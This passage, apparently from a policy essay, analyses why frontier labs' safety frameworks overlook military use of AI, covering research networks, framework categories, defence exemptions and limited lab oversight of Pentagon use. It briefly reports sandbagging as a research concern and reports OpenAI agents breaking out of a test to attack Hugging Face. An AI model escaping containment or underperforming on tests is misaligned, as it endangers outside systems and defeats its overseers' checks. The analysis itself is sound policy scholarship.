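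The chain lengths show some separation, since fewer safety–ethics pairs connect within five steps than expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics connect within that distance, so an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

### What 83% means

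The homophily figure also needs a baseline, because the share of links expected within groups depends on the groups' relative sizes. In a hypothetical network of two equally active groups, 83 of 100 co-authorship links connect people in the same group. If the groups are the same size and people choose co-authors at random, about 50 links would be within groups (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5), far fewer than 83. If the groups are split 80 to 20, random mixing would give 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so 83 would be much weaker evidence of separation. With a split of 95 to 5, it would give about 90, so 83 would mean that the groups mixed more than expected.

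Roytburg and Miller report that their result is statistically significant but don't give the level expected by chance, which can be estimated from their other percentages. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety; for ethics the figure is 68.2%. Both figures fit the overall 83.1% if about 47 links in 100 are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 are between the two. Random mixing would then put about 51 in 100 within a field. The actual share is much higher, so the two fields are largely separate.

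It is less clear what kind of separation this is. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be right, because they count 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Someone with only pure safety papers cannot have shared a paper with someone who has only pure ethics papers, so the 17 crossing links must involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side.

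Researchers' labels also come from the same papers that link them. Ten people who write two safety papers together and nothing else add 45 links, all necessarily within safety. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. Some of the 83.1% therefore reflects specialisation, which is milder than two communities avoiding each other.

The study provides only limited evidence about military AI. Its keyword lists put "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" under safety but "meaningful human control" under ethics, so a paper on autonomous weapons that used all three phrases would count as a bridge between the fields even if nobody from a lab had read it. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals, where much security scholarship appears. The military divide is probably wider than the one between safety and ethics, because safety and ethics researchers often have the same training and attend the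 same conferences, while a lab engineer and a humanitarian lawyer usually do neither. But this is a guess, and the 83.1% figure doesn't support it.

### Joint papers and shared topics

The frontier labs appear to co-author relatively few papers with outsiders of any kind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative-AI papers from five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with papers from six American universities. It mentions "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups, but only in a footnote and without a number.

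*What holds AI safety together?*, an online post by two doctoral students in the social sciences, offers similar evidence. In their set of 200 AI safety papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more than any other institution but ranked well below elite universities on a measure of ties to well-connected institutions. The students chose the papers by hand and asked readers for corrections. Several commenters objected that the set was too small, and one suggested that fellowship programmes, which borrow mentors from other institutions, might make universities look more central than they are.

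A low count of papers that labs wrote with arms-control specialists would be weak evidence of a separation specific to military AI if labs also rarely write with computer scientists at Stanford or Berkeley. Labs and security researchers have done some joint work. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic staff joined researchers from Berkeley and several security think tanks in writing up a workshop on confidence-building measures, the steps that rival states take to avoid misreading each other. Computer scientists and security scholars have also studied simulated crises together, though mostly without co-authors from the labs.

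Research on building military AI is even less informative. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) identifies three universities as the US Army's publishing partners in 2018, one of them the military's own medical school. That was long before the labs returned to military work, and the papers apply machine learning to military problems rather than study the dangers.

Researchers can study the same topics without writing together, so it also matters what the safety literature covers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted the titles and abstracts of 3,550 safety and ethics papers by the risks they address. They took many of the safety papers from the websites of labs and research institutes. Their 56 categories of safety risk range from jailbreaking to AI consciousness, but none covers targeting, escalation or autonomous weapons.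 The closest categories are the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, with 21 papers, and political destabilisation and coups, with 20.

The surveys by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh and by Strauss and colleagues are weaker evidence of a gap than they appear, because neither listed military risk as a topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote the detailed categories themselves and excluded safety papers about a single application, such as electrical grids, so they could have excluded a study of targeting software before sorting any papers. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance and misinformation, but used no military search terms. The surveys therefore can't establish how many papers on military risk the labs have written.

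Some of the relevant knowledge may be in the ethics literature, described in civilian terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned 105 ethics papers to the risk of trusting AI systems too much or too little, and 38 to ways of reducing or exploiting automation bias. An officer who has ten seconds per target faces the same problem. They also found that safety abstracts have become more similar to ethics abstracts over the years, but they warn that this may be partly because AI writing tools make everyone's prose alike.

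### People who changed sides

Career moves may connect the groups better than papers do. In the same footnote, Strauss and colleagues say that academics constantly move to company labs and back. *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by doctoral students, found that fewer than 10% of the authors it studied had more than one affiliation, but that they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two others. Most of these people had changed jobs mid-career. A few moves can therefore do a lot to connect researchers, at least within AI safety.

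The two communities have some contact through people who have worked in both. Heather Roff wrote about meaningful human control over weapons with the disarmament group Article 36 and later worked as a research scientist at DeepMind. Sarah Shoker, who wrote a book on how militaries treat men as combatants in drone warfare, led OpenAI's geopolitics team and then moved to a security research centre at Berkeley. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer, resigned over Project Maven and joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

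These are only three careers, and nobody seems to have measured how common such moves are. The most prominent recent appointments linked labs to the military itself. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, and in 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from OpenAI and Meta as reserve officers.

### Grants, access and conferences

There is less evidence on funding, although it should be easy to collect because researchers usually name their funders. Strauss and colleagues, for example, thank three foundations. Nobody seems to have surveyed the acknowledgements in military-AI research for funding from labs. The closest known case to lab funding is that of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, which has helped fund UNIDIR's programme on security and technology.

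The available evidence on access to models is about outside researchers in general. Strauss and colleagues write that only the companies hold records of how people use their models and of the safety incidents that follow, and that academic partners typically need a company's approval to publish. No available record shows how many security scholars have asked a lab for more than its public models, or how many got it.

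Conferences are the easiest kind of contact to overrate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a venue but talk past each other, on parallel panels or in sessions where each side states its priorities and nobody asks a hard question. A lab engineer could attend a week of weapons talks in Geneva and have only this kind of contact. The UN publishes participant lists for many of these meetings, so attendance can be traced, but no study appears to have checked the lists for lab employees.

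### How to measure the gap properly

A better study would list two groups of people before examining who works with whom. The first would be everyone who has published from a frontier lab since 2020, and the second would be people who have published on the dangers of military AI, whether in journals, in institute reports or from a defence test office. Classifying people by employer and subject, rather than by the keywords of the papers they share, would avoid the circularity in Roytburg and Miller's labels.

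*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over 31 months, few enough to read by hand. A search for joint papers between the labs and researchers on military AI risks would also have to include the labs' other work, but would still be manageable.

The choice of data source can affect the count of joint papers. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large open database of research, contained no papers from Anthropic, so a count based on it would have shown no joint papers for Anthropic even if some existed. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided such gaps by taking authors' affiliations directly from the PDFs of 20,549 conference papers. The same method would work on institute reports and on papers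 that labs publish only on their own websites.

The number of joint papers would need two comparisons. Reshuffling co-authors at random, while keeping each person's number of papers and each paper's number of authors, would show how many joint papers to expect by chance. Comparing with a second specialist group would show whether military AI is unusual. Biosecurity researchers would be a suitable group, because the labs already test their models for help with biological weapons. If lab researchers write with biosecurity researchers ten times as often as with targeting specialists, the gap is particular to military AI. If they rarely write with either group, the gap exists because labs are insular and has little to do with the subject.

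Researchers could use the same two lists to study the other channels. They could look up each person's career and record what they worked on in each job, search acknowledgements and annual reports for grants, and match names against participant lists. They would have to run a survey on model access, since a refused request leaves no public trace. They should also ask both sides about private briefings and unpaid advice, because the other records wouldn't show these even if a lab phoned the same humanitarian lawyer every month.

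## Why do the labs' safety programmes say little about military use?

A frontier lab's safety framework lists the dangers the lab will test for before releasing a model, and sets the point at which it will add protections or hold the model back. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research centre on AI governance, counts 11 other companies that have followed. These frameworks are the best public guide to what the labs' safety staff work on, and they contain very little about how armed forces use models.

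There are four common explanations. The labs may have chosen their risk categories with terrorists in mind. Laws on AI exempt defence, so nobody requires the labs to study military use. AI researchers may avoid military work because they dislike it. Perhaps neither donors nor customers want to pay for the research.

### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

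Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Risk categories | Other mentions of weapons or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
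| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Military computers as a possible victim of hacking |
| OpenAI, Governance | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | None in the category definitions |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "Weapons development" as a field that AI might speed up |
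| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | None in the category headings |
| Meta (2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | None in the category headings |

None of the five has a category for targeting, for autonomous weapons controlled by a state, or for escalation (the move to a more dangerous level of conflict). Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as weapons development. For now, though, it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Its policy also describes misaligned systems inside governments as a possible danger "down the line". When that version took effect in July 2026, the Pentagon had been using Claude for more than a year.

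The labs' safety categories cover people using a model in ways the lab never agreed to, and models doing things nobody wanted. Military use under a contract fits neither category. If an officer asks a licensed model to rank twelve possible targets, she isn't misusing it, and if the model ranks them as well as it can, it isn't misaligned, but the ranking may still be wrong and people may die because of it.

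Labs deal with authorised customers through their usage policies rather than their safety programmes. Anthropic openly says that its framework covers catastrophic risks, while its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. But a usage policy only determines whether the officer may use the model, and doesn't measure how often the ranking will be wrong.

The labs worry about states as well as terrorists. According to Anthropic's (2026) online version history, the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Its current policy also considers attackers supported by "top-tier states". But both provisions concern states that would steal or abuse a model, rather than states that buy one.

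OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the criteria for tracking a risk, so readers can check whether military use would qualify. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "New" means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.

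Mistaken targeting fails at least one of these criteria, and probably two. It isn't new, because armies killed the wrong people long before 2021, and a lab can't easily measure a harm that depends on the sensor, the officer and how much time the officer has. Escalation meets the criteria more easily. If a model's advice helped turn a crisis into nuclear war, the harm would be severe, irreversible and new in its cause, although the risk would still be hard to measure beforehand.

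OpenAI has a second list, however, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. In the 2025 version it includes nuclear and radiological weapons and "sandbagging", when a model underperforms in safety tests. Bad advice in a war seems to belong there. So the criteria can explain why OpenAI doesn't track targeting and escalation, but not why it hasn't listed them for research.

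### Has the focus on CBRN displaced military risk?

The best-known criticism of the labs' categories is *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024). Khlaaf and West work at AI Now, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. *Mind the Gap* argues that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has hidden the existing military uses of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

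They begin with regulation. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Such thresholds rest on the idea that more computing power brings new and dangerous abilities, such as helping people build CBRN weapons. Almost no model passed the threshold at the time. As a result, Khlaaf and colleagues point out, the order's reporting rules effectively exempted the models that armed forces were already using. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

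Their main evidence of the harm is Lavender and two other Israeli military systems, Gospel and Where's Daddy, though they acknowledge that none is a foundation model. For foundation models, they relied mostly on proposals and sales pitches. One proposal was to use pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise targets. A contractor called Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. That evidence was thin in 2024, but the argument is stronger now that the American military has used Claude to support operations against Iran.

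Third, Khlaaf and colleagues think that regulators should treat personal data in a model as they treat knowledge about pathogens, because phone records, faces and home addresses help an army find people. But the labs train on large amounts of this data. The researchers therefore suggest keeping commercial models and military systems apart, which goes well beyond adding a category to a framework.

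They are right that the labs give CBRN far more attention than targeting, as the frameworks confirm. But the claim that CBRN displaced targeting is stronger, because it implies that someone would have studied targeting if the labs had not focused on CBRN. They offer no evidence of that, such as a change in budgets or a project that a lab dropped. The labs' lists of risks can also include other subjects alongside CBRN. OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, already covered cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy.

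A safety programme can list any number of risks, but its staff have limited time, so work on other risks may have displaced some work on military use. By late 2026, though, containment was probably the main competing demand on staff time at OpenAI. In July its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company then rebuilt its internal systems to keep models off the internet during training.

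The labs can also reasonably argue that helping a small group kill thousands of people is a different problem from helping an army, and a sensible one to address first. An army has commanders, lawyers and a government that voters or other states can hold to account, and armies could find targets before language models existed. A handful of people planning a biological attack have none of these restraints, and a model might supply the expertise they lack. The lab may also be the only party able to stop them. OpenAI describes the concern as more frequent "terror events by non-state actors".

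The reply justifies ranking some risks above others, but not leaving out the lower-ranked ones. A company has some responsibility for uses it is paid to support, and several labs sell models to armed forces, whereas labs do not sell bioweapons advice. A lab also cannot assume that the customer's lawyers and commanders will catch a model's mistakes if they know less than the lab about when the model makes them.

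Some evidence also contradicts the claim that labs ignore surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. People linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities used it to build a data-collection system. The report also covers misuse of Claude for work on conventional weapons and weapons software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

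Anthropic's safety staff do investigate states' unauthorised use of Claude. This fits the explanation that labs treat authorised and unauthorised use separately better than the explanation that work on CBRN risks displaces work on military use.

### Rules that exempt defence

Most new AI laws exclude military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Its preamble gives two reasons: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights also excludes matters "relating to national defence". This reflects the organisation's founding statute, which has excluded defence since 1949, more than any judgement about AI.

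California's 2025 law on frontier AI matters more to the labs because most of them are based there. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If a model contributed to a lawful American strike that killed 60 people, the definition would exclude those deaths even though they exceeded the law's threshold of 50.

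An exemption of this kind removes a reason to do research, though it doesn't forbid it, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, covers the same four. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own tracked categories in 2025, but a year later it included harmful manipulation in the framework. It admits there that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk.

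A legal duty led OpenAI to take up a risk that it had stopped tracking and could not yet measure well. If the code had named targeting errors, OpenAI would probably have a section on those too. Once developers must show results for a category of risk, testing firms can sell evaluations for it, academics can publish benchmarks and students have a reason to specialise. Demand for such work on military risk is much lower and comes mostly from the armed forces.

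The legal exemptions for military use are a weak explanation. The European one covers only AI used exclusively for military purposes. A general model on the European market remains subject to the law even if an army also uses it, so regulators can still ask about military risks. The exemptions also came too late to explain the first frameworks, which Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in 2023, before the EU or California had passed their laws. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for those laws. The labs' categories influenced the legislators, and the laws then entrenched them.

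Governments set similar limits for the international AI summits, although no law required them to. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they declared particular concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology". In Seoul six months later, ministers singled out models that might help "non-state actors" acquire chemical or biological weapons. Governments could discuss military AI at a separate series of summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea had begun in February 2023. France brought the two subjects closer in 2025 by holding a military event alongside its AI summit. At the military event, some states signed a declaration on human control of weapons.

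The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that grew out of the Bletchley Park AI summit, covers only "general-purpose AI". That scope is a good reason to leave out missile guidance software, but not a chatbot that helps choose targets. The 2025 edition has sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs, copyright and the environment, but none on military use.

The national AI institutes have closer links to defence. Britain renamed its institute in 2025 to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory. Its American counterpart concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In 2024, under an earlier name, the American institute set up a taskforce with the Pentagon and other agencies, and the taskforce's remit included "conventional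 military capabilities". Some of the missing research may therefore be classified. But a taskforce that studies how America's enemies could use a model may not necessarily study how the model fails when American officers use it.

### What AI researchers think of military work

Perhaps the people who build AI don't want to deal with the military. The best data on this are old, from a survey in September and October 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) responded at least in part. Each respondent saw two of three military applications and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they supported or opposed other researchers working on them.

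Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed such work, compared with 6% for military logistics. If their organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military an average trust score of 0.73 out of 3, where 1 meant "not too much trust". The American public had given it 1.56 a year earlier.

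Distrust of the armed forces among staff could keep military risk off a lab's agenda. Distrustful researchers may not want the security clearances and close contact with the military that the subject requires, and managers may avoid a topic that divides the staff. OpenAI's reported worry about its employees before the GenAI.mil deal is some evidence of the latter.

But people who oppose a weapon can still study its dangers, and often have a stronger motive to do so. In the same survey, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons were also engaging with the subject. The gap between 58% and 6% is further evidence against a general aversion, because respondents distinguished sharply between military uses.

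The intentions people reported to Zhang and colleagues are also a poor predictor of their actions. Very few Google employees resigned over Project Maven, although the comparison is rough because Maven was not an autonomous weapon. In 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts.

No later survey seems to have repeated the questions with a comparable sample. In a 2020 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most of the AI professionals surveyed in American industry were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. The largest recent survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents, included questions about engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers but not about working for armed forces. Since then Russia's war in Ukraine has continued, the labs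 have taken military contracts, and many of their current employees have joined knowing this. We therefore can't assume that the 2019 figures describe the people who write safety frameworks today.

### Who would pay for the research?

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded" in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. It argues that the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian questions, while the few researchers who study strategic dangers, such as automation bias and nuclear instability, receive even less money. It also considers a treaty banning "killer robots" less promising than practical measures between rival states.

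Its summary gives no figures for how much funding the field receives or needs. Founders Pledge was also recommending the subject to donors, and neglect is one of the main arguments used in that kind of advice. The claim is plausible, but it is only one well-informed opinion.

A shortage of donations for research on escalation could help explain the labs' frameworks, but only indirectly, because the labs don't rely on charity to fund their testing. Labs borrow many of their safety ideas from outside. OpenAI, for example, credits the idea of a responsible scaling policy to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The foundation Open Philanthropy, a large donor to both biosecurity and AI safety, paid for specialists in both fields. If donors had supported as many researchers on escalation, the labs might have had ready-made threat models to adopt, though nobody has tested this.

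Commercial interest is a more direct explanation. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. The threshold for biological weapons loses OpenAI few sales because hardly any paying customers want such weapons. A threshold for targeting would apply to a capability that a military customer might be buying, and a bad test result could oblige the lab to hold the model back. Anthropic acknowledges more generally that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

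Yet the omission predates most of the labs' military business. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before either had opened its models to the Pentagon. Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024, while Google still promised not to build weapons. Only Meta opened its models to defence agencies before publishing its first framework, by about three months.

Commercial interest might explain why no lab added military use later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates the second version of the framework to 4 February 2025, the same day that Google deleted its promise on weapons. That would have been a natural time to start testing for the uses Google had just stopped ruling out, but it didn't do so.

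Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over two limits on military use that a company thinking only of revenue would have given up. Its leaders also had motives for military work besides money. In February, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. But Anthropic fought for its limits in contract talks, not through its safety framework. It issued five versions of that framework between February and July 2026, as the dispute went through talks and then the courts, and none introduced a test for targeting. In November, Amodei's (2026) opening examples of the dangers of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* were cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

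### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that the labs built their frameworks around unauthorised users and misbehaving models, as their own documents show. This explains why Anthropic investigates Malian surveillance but has no test for an American target list. It also fits the history, since the first frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google date from a time when company rules still kept the models out of most military work, leaving little authorised use to assess. When the rules changed, the labs rewrote their usage policies but left the risk categories mostly unchanged. Meta is the exception to this history, and it may have copied the others.

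The legal exemptions rank second. They came too late to cause the omission, but OpenAI returned manipulation to its list, which is good evidence that a legal duty changes what a lab assesses. Commercial interest ranks third. The motive is obvious and the timing fits the years since 2024, but no published document or testimony shows a lab leaving out a military risk to protect a sale.

The claim that CBRN displaced military risk has weaker support than the explanations above, because the focus on CBRN is well documented but there is little evidence that it displaced anything. The shortage of philanthropic money has even weaker support, since there are no figures for it and it is only indirectly connected to the labs. Researchers' attitudes are the weakest explanation. They are the subject of the only proper survey, but its data are from 2019, and strong opposition to autonomous weapons gives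 researchers at least as much reason to study them as to avoid them.

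## What can neither outside researchers nor the labs see?

Before a lab could add targeting errors to its safety framework, it would have to know how officers use its model, and most of that information stays inside the military. Secrecy keeps it from independent researchers, and also keeps more of it from the labs than their Pentagon contracts might suggest.

### From the lab to the battlefield

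Claude is the best-documented case, because Anthropic's lawsuits required the company and the Pentagon to explain how the military runs it. In principle, someone could observe the model at five points, from the public version to its use in a military operation.

| | Anthropic | Pentagon and its contractors | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | Monitors use and can sometimes intervene | Can test it | Can test it |
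| Government version | Trains it, but cannot see prompts after delivery | Test it before approval, then use it | No access |
| Host | Cannot reach the deployed model | Run the cloud and the platform | No access |
| Application | No direct view | Build it and use it | No access |
| Operation | Only what others tell it | The military sees it | Leaks and press reports |

Outsiders can test the public model as much as they like, but their results may not hold for the government version, because Anthropic adjusts how often the model refuses for official customers. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, came from the commercial model.

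Claude Gov, the government version, also produces a record that safety researchers would want. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. During the dispute, the blogger thezvi had given a different account in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, based partly on private sources, in which classifiers could refuse or flag requests and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court had stronger evidence, a declaration from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Anthropic had a motive to play down its access, since it was defending itself against a charge of potential sabotage, but the government had an equally strong motive to prove otherwise. In April, Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch", as Axios reported.

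*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military reaches Claude through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. It is unclear how much of the traffic either company's staff can read.

OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its cloud-only deployment keeps cleared staff "in the loop". If so, OpenAI may see things that Anthropic could not. But a model's location is weak evidence of how it is used. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered a cloud-only arrangement during its own negotiations and rejected it because a drone in a combat zone can connect to a distant data centre.

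The application is even harder to see into, because the language model is only part of it. People at Palantir told Albergotti that such models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customised application, often to make it easier to use or to search data. In the example of the officer with twelve possible targets, Claude might only have summarised the intercepted messages, while other software scored the people who sent them. If the list contained a civilian, no one could tell from the prompts alone whether the mistake came from Claude's summary, the scoring software or an old phone record.

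Proprietary AI systems may leave even the Pentagon without the data it needs to monitor their performance. Toh and Ayoub (2026) raise this as a question in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, but they don't document a case.

Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, depends on others to tell him how the military uses the company's tools in an operation. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike, he answered that he did not know.

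### Did Anthropic ask about the Maduro raid?

American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as to prepare for it, but Axios couldn't confirm what Claude had done. Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, and he thought it had played no meaningful part.

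Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about what followed. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude. The official thought the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot". In Albergotti's version, the raid came up at a regular check-in between the two companies, and the Palantir executive sensed disapproval and told the Pentagon. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the model had been deployed.

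Anthropic called the account of the exchange "false". Its spokesman said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

That exception leaves room for some kind of conversation. Someone could ask "How did Claude do?" as a technical question and be heard as giving a warning. Scientific American reported Anthropic's position more narrowly, as a denial that the outreach was meant to signal disapproval. The government's evidence in the lawsuit didn't establish whether the concern was about Claude's competence, the law or morality. Some exchange about the raid probably took place, but the claim that it included an objection is unproven and comes mainly from officials who were in a dispute with the company.

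In either version, Anthropic could not see the prompts. In February a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy, and a spokesperson said the company worked closely with partners to ensure compliance. Anthropic could base that confidence only on what the customer and its contractors chose to report.

The Pentagon's alarm was understandable too, because Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work. Michael later said on a podcast that he had wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He was right to worry about relying on one supplier. But his March memo went further, citing the fact that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" as one reason to treat the company as a risk.

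Engine makers routinely ask how their engines performed and use the answers to make the next ones safer. If the Pentagon treats a lab's question about how its model performed as a sign of disloyalty, other labs have a reason not to ask. There is no evidence yet that any of them has held back, but it would be hard to detect if they had.

### What the released contracts contain

In September 2026, The Intercept published its findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. It had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, along with later amendments.

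The four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The agreements also provide for a good deal of contact:

- The Pentagon may give the labs benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
- The labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is going, and comment on its AI strategy. Google also briefs it on adversaries' use of AI and runs seminars on "responsible AI".
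- Engineers and policy experts from all four labs join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented situation.
- The labs carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning that they predict what could go wrong with coming models.

This is a much closer relationship than an ordinary software sale, and it gives the labs some knowledge of military use. With a benchmark dataset for a military task, a lab could measure how often its model gets that task wrong. A lab may therefore know a lot about what the Pentagon wants in general without knowing anything about what happened on a particular night. These exercises may include some of the work on military risk that is missing from the labs' published frameworks.

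The contracts are mostly evidence of what the labs and the Pentagon were allowed or obliged to do, rather than what they actually did. The Pentagon could share benchmarks, but nothing released so far establishes that it shared any, what they measured, or whether a tabletop exercise ever dealt with a mistaken strike.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, went further, telling The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thought the companies' red lines looked doubtful because they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". The contracts do mention refining models for autonomous systems, but the phrase could also cover software that defends a network or drives a supply truck, so it doesn't by itself show that a lab agreed to build an autonomous weapon.

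None of the contract provisions The Intercept describes gives independent researchers a role. The labs forecast the risks of their own products, and the Pentagon receives the forecasts. In the contracts, the Pentagon justifies this by crediting the labs with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. She said the labs had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and had favoured risks that suit them, such as an arms race.

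The labs know their next models better than anyone, so it would be foolish to leave them out of forecasting the risks. But the company that forecasts a model's risks also sells the model, and no outsider gets to compare the forecast with what happened, unless the redacted parts of the contracts provide for it. The government blacked out the work it later added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

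Under its amended contract of 27 February, for use on classified networks, OpenAI will also embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region. The government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section, so the public can't check how much OpenAI's people are entitled to see. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, where one would expect to find it.

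### "Minimal refusal rates"

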